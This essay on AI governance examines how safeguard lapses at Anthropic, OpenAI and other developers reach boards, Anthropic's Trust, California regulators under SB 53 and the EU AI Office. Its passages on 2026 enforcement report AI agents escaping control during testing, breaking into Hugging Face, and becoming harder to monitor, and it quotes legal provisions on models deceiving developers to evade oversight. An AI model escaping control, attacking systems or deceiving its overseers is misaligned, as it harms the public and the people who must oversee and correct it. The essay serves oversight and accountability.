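When Anthropic departs from a safeguard described in a Risk Report, it generally includes noteworthy cases in the next report. These can include temporary lapses, and Anthropic has to discuss how they affected the overall level of risk. It doesn't define "noteworthy". Changes to safeguards have their own heading, but the entry can be short. In one Risk Report's chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons, it takes up only part of a page.

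Anthropic's August 14, 2026 report contains much more serious disclosures, including that contractors used models without biological filters for eleven months, that contractors got hold of a key, and that models' reasoning was repeatedly exposed to the training process.

The missing filters also undermined an earlier Risk Report. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", although the gap was still open when the company published it. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. The board and the Trust were entitled to the underlying February report, but it would not have alerted them to the gap, because the assessment left out those platforms.

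The August account is detailed for a public document, closer to a case file than to a trend report. It gives the cause, the duration, the number of people and exchanges, and how the company looked for misuse. Anthropic also admits that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and it infers an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Anthropic published the account about four months after the gap closed.

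Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing a key, and contained the problem within 90 minutes. A tip like this does not fit easily into a process for staff reports, so the Risk Report may have been the only place where Anthropic's policy clearly required it to tell the board or the Trust.

Anthropic also gave the AI model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Outside readers cannot make this comparison. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the material as candid and largely faithful, but one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment.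 According to the review, Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

A Claude model reviewing its developer's assessment of Claude models has a conflict of interest, which the review acknowledged. Anthropic also chose the question and controlled access. Any bias probably favored the company, so I would put little weight on the praise and find the criticisms more credible. The review also said that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the estimated risk from misaligned models from very low to low. The board and the Trust may have learned of this disagreement from the internal feedback that Anthropic must share with them.

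The newsletter writer thezvi was at first skeptical of Risk Reports but now says he was wrong. He thinks Anthropic disclosed alarming information it could have withheld, and he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. His approval depends on the company not silently leaving out the worst. GovAI similarly cautions that the reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what the company chooses to report about itself.

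### Whether the Trust should see more

The case for sending noncompliance records to the Trust rests on its independence and its power over directors. Trustees own no stake in Anthropic, so they don't profit when a launch goes ahead on time. Suppose management told the board about the untested filter in October, and the board did nothing until spring. The Trust could replace directors it had elected, but it would have no sure way of finding out what the board knew. If the trustees received the same quarterly update as the board, they could judge the directors' response as well as management's conduct.

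Each additional reader of noncompliance records may discourage staff from reporting, even anonymously. Directors are also legally responsible for overseeing the company, and if trustees began investigating individual cases, managers might have to answer to both the board and the Trust. These seem to be better arguments against giving the Trust every case file than against giving it the board's update.

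Critics of the Trust doubt that it would do much with better information. Its founding terms allow a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic did not specify the required supermajority in its announcement. The Trust's access to safety information is even less secure, because the board only has to consult the trustees before rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy.

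The Trust can also seem slow to act. It took eight months from the announcement to seat its first director, and another year to seat the second. The Next Web points out that, as of August 2026, the Trust had not used its power to request an external review. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Trust had held that power only since April 29 and, until the August report came out, had only the February report to review. On May 8, METR published its review of one section of the February report. The August report is a better test of whether the Trust will use its power, given the failures the report discloses and the disagreement over its risk rating.

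Anthropic replied in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment, and that stockholders needed a failsafe in case the untested design went wrong. The powers Anthropic added in April 2026 partly answer the complaint that the Trust is weak, but they don't remove the failsafe. One employee has also defended the wider system for raising concerns, saying that Anthropic has good norms for voicing safety worries openly and taking them seriously. If that is right, formal channels matter less, but a trustee cannot easily tell whether those norms still hold as the company grows.

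The Trust's power to request a review may become important. Anthropic otherwise has to commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its research is significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, so the requirement probably doesn't apply yet. For now, the Trust is the only body outside management with an explicit right under the policy to demand such a review.

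Outside reviewers see nearly all of the Risk Report, since Anthropic may redact their copy only for legal reasons. They can publish their disagreements and criticize the redactions in the public version, provided they don't reveal confidential information. Their reviews can also lead to changes in the report. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the February section, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in the updated one. METR recommended reading the original, which was based on the report as METR first received it.

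A review of this kind examines Anthropic's evidence and reasoning about risk, and the policy does not entitle the reviewers to see noncompliance files. The yearly third-party procedural review is more closely related to those files, but Anthropic does not say that the Trust will receive the results. A trustee who learns of a lapse from a Risk Report can therefore ask for an outside opinion on Anthropic's analysis, but has no stated right to see the original staff report of the problem.

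## California SB 53: quarterly sharing of anonymous disclosures

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to raise safety concerns. Developers must share these disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Anthropic's similar promise of quarterly updates to its board is voluntary, and the company can change it by revising its policy.

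SB 53 is the more modest successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Analysts for a California Assembly committee said the new bill took "a very light-touch approach". It applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must run the anonymous disclosure channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI was the only publicly known company in that group as of January 26, 2026. Others have probably joined it since.

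### Who may disclose, and about what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the text of section 1107.1(e) of the state's Labor Code, which governs the anonymous disclosure channel. The channel is open to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include theft of model weights that leads to injury or property damage, and loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone.

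In the invented quarter, an engineer who tests the biological weapons filter would almost certainly qualify, but other cases are less clear. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security arguably addresses the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could cover much of a company's staff, while a narrow one might cover only the safety team.

Contractors are a clearer omission. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the definition leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors. If one of the contractors using Anthropic's models had noticed the missing biological filters, SB 53 would not have entitled them to use the channel.

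A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that the information points to one of two things. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

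- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The other possible subject is a violation of SB 53's own rules for developers, which the employee can report without having to show any danger.

The developer must update the discloser every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. The Legislature set no deadline for finishing the investigation. To update someone whose name it doesn't know, a company needs a two-way system, such as Anthropic's hotline, which gives a password to people who file reports.

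A company must share the disclosures with its officers and directors whether or not it has substantiated them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is neither an officer nor a director, so SB 53 doesn't entitle it to the disclosures. If OpenAI's for-profit company counts as the developer, Zico Kolter isn't entitled to them either, because he sits only on the nonprofit's board.

The duty to share has an exception for an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. The exception covers the chief executive, for whom Anthropic's policy has no equivalent rule. But the Legislature wrote only that the duty "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director", which removes the accused person's right to the disclosure without expressly forbidding anyone to pass it on.

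### When a deviation breaks the law

Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because the law says "comply with", a developer that doesn't follow its own framework may violate state law. If the invented developer's framework requires testing the filter every quarter, the engineer can use the channel to report that nobody ran the test, without having to estimate how many people a failed filter might kill.

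The duty to comply has no exception for small lapses. If a company's SB 53 framework had included Anthropic's old three-month deadline for evaluations, finishing three days late would have been a violation. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, so a court would presumably set it low for such a short delay.

A manager's approval doesn't necessarily excuse a deviation from the framework either. If the framework lets the head of safeguards postpone a test, the nine extensions may comply with it. Otherwise, the company approved something nine times that it had told the public it wouldn't do. The engineer doesn't have to resolve this before using the channel, since a good-faith belief is enough.

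However, the duty to comply applies to the framework that a company adopts under SB 53, which for Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework. A breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy alone might not violate that duty, although a materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal. Developers can also loosen their frameworks without the state's approval under SB 53, but they must publish any material change and their justification for it within 30 days.

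This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises. If a company promises to test a filter "as appropriate" instead of by September 30, it has no clear deadline to miss, and an employee has much less to report.

### What stays outside the channel

The quarterly duty covers only what employees disclose through the channel. If no covered employee submits an entry from the invented developer's log, SB 53 does not require the company to show any of the log to a director. The people who asked for the extensions and the manager who approved them are unlikely to report themselves. The duty also excludes monitoring alerts and the findings of internal reviews unless an employee discloses them.

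The channel therefore works best for deviations that staff notice and disagree about. It would have done little about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India unless the employee who mentioned the test to a director had filed a disclosure instead.

### Full text or summary

SB 53 requires that "the disclosures and responses of the process" go to officers and directors. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note to employers, describes the duty as sharing "summaries of disclosures and responses". A company that follows the note could keep the original disclosures from its board.

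The note doesn't explain its wording, which may be a loose paraphrase. Such alerts do simplify the law. For example, the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) states that all frontier developers must set up the internal channel, but the law requires this only of large ones.

The wording of SB 53 suggests that developers must share more than a summary of the disclosures each quarter. Elsewhere in the act, the California Legislature used "summary" for the risk assessments that developers send to the state and "anonymized and aggregated information" for the state's annual reports. Courts often presume that different words in a statute mean different things. The Legislature also told courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which include greater transparency.

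SB 53 can also reasonably be read to allow summaries instead of full copies. Legislators didn't write "copies" or "in full", and a paragraph can convey the substance of a complaint. They also required the channel to be anonymous, and circulating a complaint word for word may reveal who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI describes the duty as giving the board quarterly "updates" on the disclosures and responses, which fits either reading.

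Whether a one-page digest complies probably depends on what is on the page. Suppose the engineer's disclosure lists all nine postponements, identifies the manager who approved them and points out that the reason given in July came back in September. A digest that tells directors only that the company received four disclosures and closed three has shared a count, which would be hard to defend under either reading. A better digest might devote a paragraph to each disclosure:

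> An employee alleged that the company had repeatedly postponed a required filter test. Management found that each postponement had approval.

A court might accept this, but the directors would still not know that one manager had signed every extension. The word "approval" would also reassure them about the subject of the engineer's complaint.

"Responses" is ambiguous too. It most naturally means what the company did about a disclosure. But the exception for accused officers mentions an employee alleging wrongdoing "in a disclosure or response", which suggests that an employee's later messages may also count. If so, directors should also see, for example, an engineer's reply disputing management's explanation.

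Sharing the full text of a disclosure risks identifying its author in a small team. If four people work on the filter test and two were on leave in mid-July, a disclosure that describes a conversation on July 12 narrows the author to the other two, and a familiar turn of phrase could reveal which one wrote it. The recipients include officers, who may supervise the people concerned. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who made an internal report, especially if they open the channel only to covered employees, and notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying.

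The company can avoid much of this conflict by separating the disclosure from the records it concerns. The nine log entries don't reveal who complained if many people can read the log. The company could give directors those entries in full, with their dates and approvals, and a version of the complaint edited to protect the engineer. It could first check the edits with the engineer through the anonymous channel. SB 53 doesn't require these steps, but they would give directors the evidence they need at less risk to the engineer.

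Delaware's duty of oversight may also lead companies to prefer a digest, which puts fewer red flags in directors' papers.

The consequences of sending directors too little are also uncertain. SB 53's $1 million penalty covers specified failures under the act's rules for developers in the Business and Professions Code, but doesn't mention the Labor Code section that contains the quarterly duty. An employee can seek an injunction over a violation of that section, and a court may award attorney's fees if the employee wins. But the employee who made the disclosure receives monthly updates on the investigation, not a copy of what the directors received, so an incomplete summary would be hard to detect. Suing would also probably end the employee's anonymity.

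### What the state receives instead

This table lists the records the state receives under SB 53. The law doesn't give any state official a right to inspect a developer's log of deviations or the disclosures that go to its board.

| Record | Recipient | Deadline | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | Exempt from the state's public records law |
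| Notice of an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery | No specific rule in SB 53 |
| Summary of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Exempt from the public records law, and open only to staff with a specific need to know |
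| Covered employee's report | Attorney General or a federal authority | None | Exempt from the state's public records law |

A large developer that fails to file an incident report or a risk summary faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

Even an incident report contains little raw material. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The nine postponements would not qualify as an incident unless harm followed. The main exception to the actual-harm requirement applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

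The public will get two annual reports containing only anonymized, aggregated information. Beginning January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce one on incidents, and the Attorney General must produce one on covered employees' reports. The two offices may also send individual reports to legislators, the governor, federal officials or state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security.

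The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the state could do much with some of this information. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when a risk is catastrophic but nobody has broken the law. The doubt about the Attorney General applies less when a company deviates from its published framework, because that is itself grounds for a penalty.

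### Protection for the person who discloses

The Institute for Law & AI singles out the quarterly duty for praise, arguing that regular reports give the board an accurate view of employees' concerns and a way to oversee the disclosure channel. This seems right if directors receive enough of each disclosure to judge how management handled it.

Its criticisms mostly concern what happens if the discloser loses anonymity. An employee may use the internal channel on a good-faith belief, but section 1107.1 protects against retaliation only if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" the disclosure. Someone who honestly misreads a complicated framework could use the channel properly and still have no claim under that section. State officials can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, though the employee can also sue for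 damages.

The Legislature didn't explain what makes an internal process "reasonable". A company might have the channel run by its own lawyers or by an executive whom employees may want to report. An employee who goes to the Attorney General gets no explicit guarantee of anonymity or confidentiality.

Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, is harsher and thinks SB 53's qualifications make it nearly unusable for whistleblowers. She argues that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, is arbitrary and very hard to prove, and that the remedies are unclear. Her objection to the threshold is strong for an employee who fears a disaster but can't point to a broken rule. It matters much less for an employee who reports a deviation from the framework, because that is a violation they can report without meeting the threshold.

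Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI also disagree about employees who aren't "covered". SB 53 preserves these employees' rights under California's general whistleblower law. Luskin finds the meaning of this provision unclear and takes it as a sign that many AI workers lack the new protections. The Institute for Law & AI reads the general law as protecting any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, including through the internal channel. But the company might not give that employee access to the channel.

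### Enforcement in 2026

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and according to Fortune (2026), the framework called for special protections for such models against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the group had misread it, and that the protections were necessary only when high cyber risk came with long-range autonomy. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state".

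Both sides were arguing over published documents. An internal record of who adopted OpenAI's reading, and when, would help establish whether the company relied on it before the release or came up with it afterwards. Routine filings under SB 53 would not necessarily give the state that record.

In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision rather than SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, since a claim of unlawful business practices can rest on a breach of another statute. The choice has practical advantages because Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits, while SB 53's enforcement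 clause provides only for penalties. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum.

Bonta's office got information by investigating. It served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), or in October, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta's office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions and that the full extent of the problem is unknown.

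OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports the company published after the attack and says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court had ruled on the state's allegations when it filed them. Because incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI had already reported to the Office of Emergency Services.

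Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026, but they sued under the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

### Pressure to change the law

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had to leave out the third-party audits that were in SB 1047. In February 2026 he predicted audit rules might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditors that September, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

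The federal government could also weaken SB 53. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation of AI, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had already asked whether it could override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected to the FCC's inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An executive order doesn't by itself cancel a state statute, but SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

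Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers may then follow the federal standard instead. This option covers only incident reporting, so a developer that chose it would still have to run the anonymous channel and share disclosures with its directors every quarter.

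## The EU Code of Practice: what the AI Office receives and what it must ask for

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to record any failure to follow their own safety framework, along with the reasons. They do not expressly promise to send that record to the AI Office, but the Office can ask for it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses.

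### A voluntary code and a binding law

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect their models and report serious incidents, but it mostly doesn't specify how. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice to supply the detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the Code, or in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

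The relevant part of the Code is the Safety and Security chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. It covers models with "systemic risk", a status the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign the Code. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has not made the signatories' promises about recording deviations.

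### What a Framework assessment records

Those promises are in Measure 1.3 of the chapter. A signatory must carry out a Framework assessment every 12 months from the release of its model. It must do one sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the adequacy of its framework or its adherence to that framework.

The assessment covers whether the framework is adequate for the company's models now and over the next 12 months, and whether the company has adhered to it. The adherence part must include "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence" since the last assessment, and any measures the company needs to take to keep following the framework. If either creates a risk of future non-adherence, the company must also write a remediation plan.

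The word "any" makes Measure 1.3 broader than most of the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic puts "noteworthy" deviations in its Risk Reports, and it used to tell its directors about "substantial" ones. Measure 1.3 has no such threshold. In the invented quarter, if the framework required the filter test, a faithful assessment would list all nine postponements with the reason for each, so "Test data not ready" would appear in both July and September.

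But it wouldn't have to name the manager who approved them. The developer also writes the assessment, so an employee could summarize the nine postponements in one line about scheduling delays.

As under SB 53, a company with a vague framework has less to report, and Measure 1.1 requires only a "high-level description" of most of the company's processes.

Events can also take a long time to appear in an assessment. A postponement in July might not be included until the following summer, unless the company decided that the postponement had materially undermined adherence.

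### Why the assessment can stay in the company

Under Measure 1.4, signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their framework, and to each update, within five business days of approving it internally. The measure does not mention the Framework assessment, and the Code's recitals seem a weak basis for requiring signatories to send it. The recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which could support a broader duty, but the drafters set explicit deadlines for the documents they wanted companies to send.

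Some of an assessment's findings may reach the AI Office indirectly. If a company changes its framework after an assessment, it has to include a changelog explaining how and why. The Office is more likely to learn that a company changed a rule than that it broke one. When Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, it extended the interval from three months to six in response. If the Code had applied then, the AI Office would have received the new interval and an explanation. If Anthropic had kept the three-month interval and resolved to meet it in future, Measure 1.4 would not have required it to send anything.

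The AI Office can ask for the assessment, though. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the "processes, measures, and key decisions" in their risk management so that they can show on request that they have followed the chapter. A Framework assessment is the obvious evidence that a company has followed Measure 1.3.

### What arrives automatically

This table sorts the main records by how they reach the AI Office.

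| Record | How the AI Office gets it | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and its updates | Automatically, unredacted | Within five business days of internal approval |
| Model Report | Automatically, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise | By the model's release, then within five business days of an approved update |
| Serious incident report | Automatically, with any redactions other EU law requires | First report within 2 to 15 days, final report within 60 days of resolution |
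| Framework assessment | On request | The company completes one at least yearly |
| Detailed description of the model, its evaluations and its safety measures | On request | The company keeps it for at least 10 years after release |
| Key decisions about risk | On request | The company may compile the record after receiving the request |

The Model Report is the company's case for releasing a model. It must justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable, explain how the company decided to proceed, and describe every safety measure and its limitations. Signatories generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver a report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

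A Model Report could expose the untested filter, since the developer would have to explain why it considered the filter robust, but the developer might just cite an older test. The report also can't disclose problems the company doesn't know about. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report overlooked the contractor platforms, and a Model Report written at the same time could easily have missed them too.

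For each relevant evaluation, the report that signatories send the AI Office must include at least five random samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs, and the Office can ask for more. The Code does not require signatories to send a similar sample of their own exceptions or internal complaints.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

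- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights.

The first report includes the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. A root cause analysis and any patterns connected to the incident, including data on near misses, can come later. The AI Office therefore receives near-miss data automatically only as part of a report on a serious incident.

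A near miss alone, such as the contractors' misuse of a key to Anthropic's models, can require an updated Model Report, but only if it materially undermines the company's argument that the risks are acceptable. A near miss can also prompt an early Framework assessment, which the company could keep to itself.

The Code of Practice warns in its recitals that the information leading up to a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. It therefore has companies keep track of relevant information beforehand and retain the documentation for at least five years.

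### Assurance for the supervisory board

The Code also requires that someone inside the company be responsible for giving assurance, meaning a reasoned judgment that its risk management processes work. Under Measure 8.1, this assurance goes to the board in its supervisory role "or another suitable independent body". Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might count as such a body, but Anthropic could satisfy the measure by reporting to its board instead.

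Under the Code, companies can follow a model arrangement that is presumed sufficient. In this arrangement, a committee of the supervisory board oversees risk management, and an executive with no responsibility for research or product development, such as a chief risk officer, monitors it. A chief audit executive or someone in a similar role provides assurance, with support from an internal audit team and, where appropriate, outside reviewers.

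This would help in the invented quarter, because an auditor who didn't answer to the head of safeguards could compare the test schedule with the approvals. But assurance concerns whether the system as a whole is adequate, so the auditor could report that the exception process generally worked. The measure would not require anyone to show directors the nine postponements. The Code links the Framework assessment to a board only in an example for smaller companies, whose supervisory boards might approve it.

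### What the AI Office can compel

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a model provider is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists what each request must include: its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the implementing act that took effect on August 10, 2026, which sets out how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects independent experts.

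An evaluation would show whether the invented developer's filter works, but the AI Office would need the log to learn that the team had postponed the test nine times. The Office could probably demand the relevant entries under Article 91, because they help show whether the developer is managing systemic risk.

The AI Office has a strong power to follow up a suspicion, but demanding the whole log would be harder to justify. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to request only data that is strictly necessary for their task. A company could object that most entries in its log are irrelevant to the stated purpose.

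Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can apply to breaches of the Act, failure to answer a request, and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

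A developer that breaks its own framework can violate SB 53, but it does not by that alone violate the AI Act. The Commission would have to connect the untested filter to a duty in the Act, such as the duty to mitigate systemic risk. A signatory would still be in an awkward position, because the Code commits it to carrying out its framework and it had offered its adherence to the Code as evidence that it complies with the Act.

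### The first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their models' break-ins, the summer's best-known incidents, before the public heard about them, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

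The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them that week as the first use of the new powers. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes such requests to model providers as legally binding, though the title could suggest that answering was optional.

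The Commission confirmed on September 1 that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). The safety inquiry was smaller than that figure suggests. According to Mondaq, the 30-odd companies received questions about copyright and training data, while a separate set of safety requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

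All the companies answered the safety requests, but on November 6 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and how the two companies had changed their practices. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

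Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had reports on individual cases but didn't know the total, and raw records are less useful to a regulator that can't tell how many are missing. The director in the invented quarter who saw only the trend report had the opposite problem, because that report gave totals without individual cases.

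Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, in which case there may be no record to request.

### Whether the law reaches testing

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act applies to the break-ins, because they happened while companies were testing their models. According to Constantin, some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

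The answer matters for noncompliance records because many deviations occur before release. A team might skip an evaluation or run a model in a poorly isolated environment, and if nothing escaped, the official's reading could leave the record outside the Commission's powers. Signatories have promised to manage risks and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. But if the Act does not cover testing, the AI Office may be unable to enforce that promise.

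### The case for giving the AI Office more

A regulator can compare companies, which no board can do. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen, in an October speech to the AI Office's scientific panel, mentioned loss-of-control incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators. Directors at each company might see one weak test environment and assume the fault was theirs alone. An official with deviation records from all the companies might notice the same weakness several times, perhaps before any agent escaped. Reports that arrive only after serious incidents come too late to reveal such a weakness beforehand.

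A regulator also represents people who bear the risk but have no say in the company. If an untested filter let someone use a model to make a weapon, most of the victims would be neither shareholders nor employees. Directors can consider that danger when deciding whether to delay a launch, but they have commercial reasons to go ahead. Unlike Anthropic's Trust or an invited reviewer, the AI Office can also compel a reluctant company to answer.

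In November 2026, three civil society groups made a related argument in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes. They said that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Noncompliance records would be a good place to start, because they show where a company's practice differs from what it declared. Confidentiality rules make sharing these records with the AI Office less risky than publishing them, because the office could read about a weak safeguard without revealing it to attackers.

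The main drawback is that the regulator reading the records can also impose fines, which gives staff a reason to write less. The Code helps somewhat, because its signs of a healthy risk culture include internal reporting channels that employees actively use. Officials can cite this as a reason to treat a log with many entries as a good sign, though companies may not trust them to do so. Some regulators in older industries have long experience of reading company logs directly.

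The AI Office can also learn what to request from an employee's tip. The chairs of the drafting group recommended a dedicated channel that would allow anonymous communication, and Mätzler reports that the Office has launched a whistleblower tool. An engineer who used it to report the filter test would give officials a specific reason to demand the nine entries.

### Whether anyone could read the records

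The AI Office may have too few people to read what it could obtain. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before its enforcement powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. They also complained that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier because staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines. A report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

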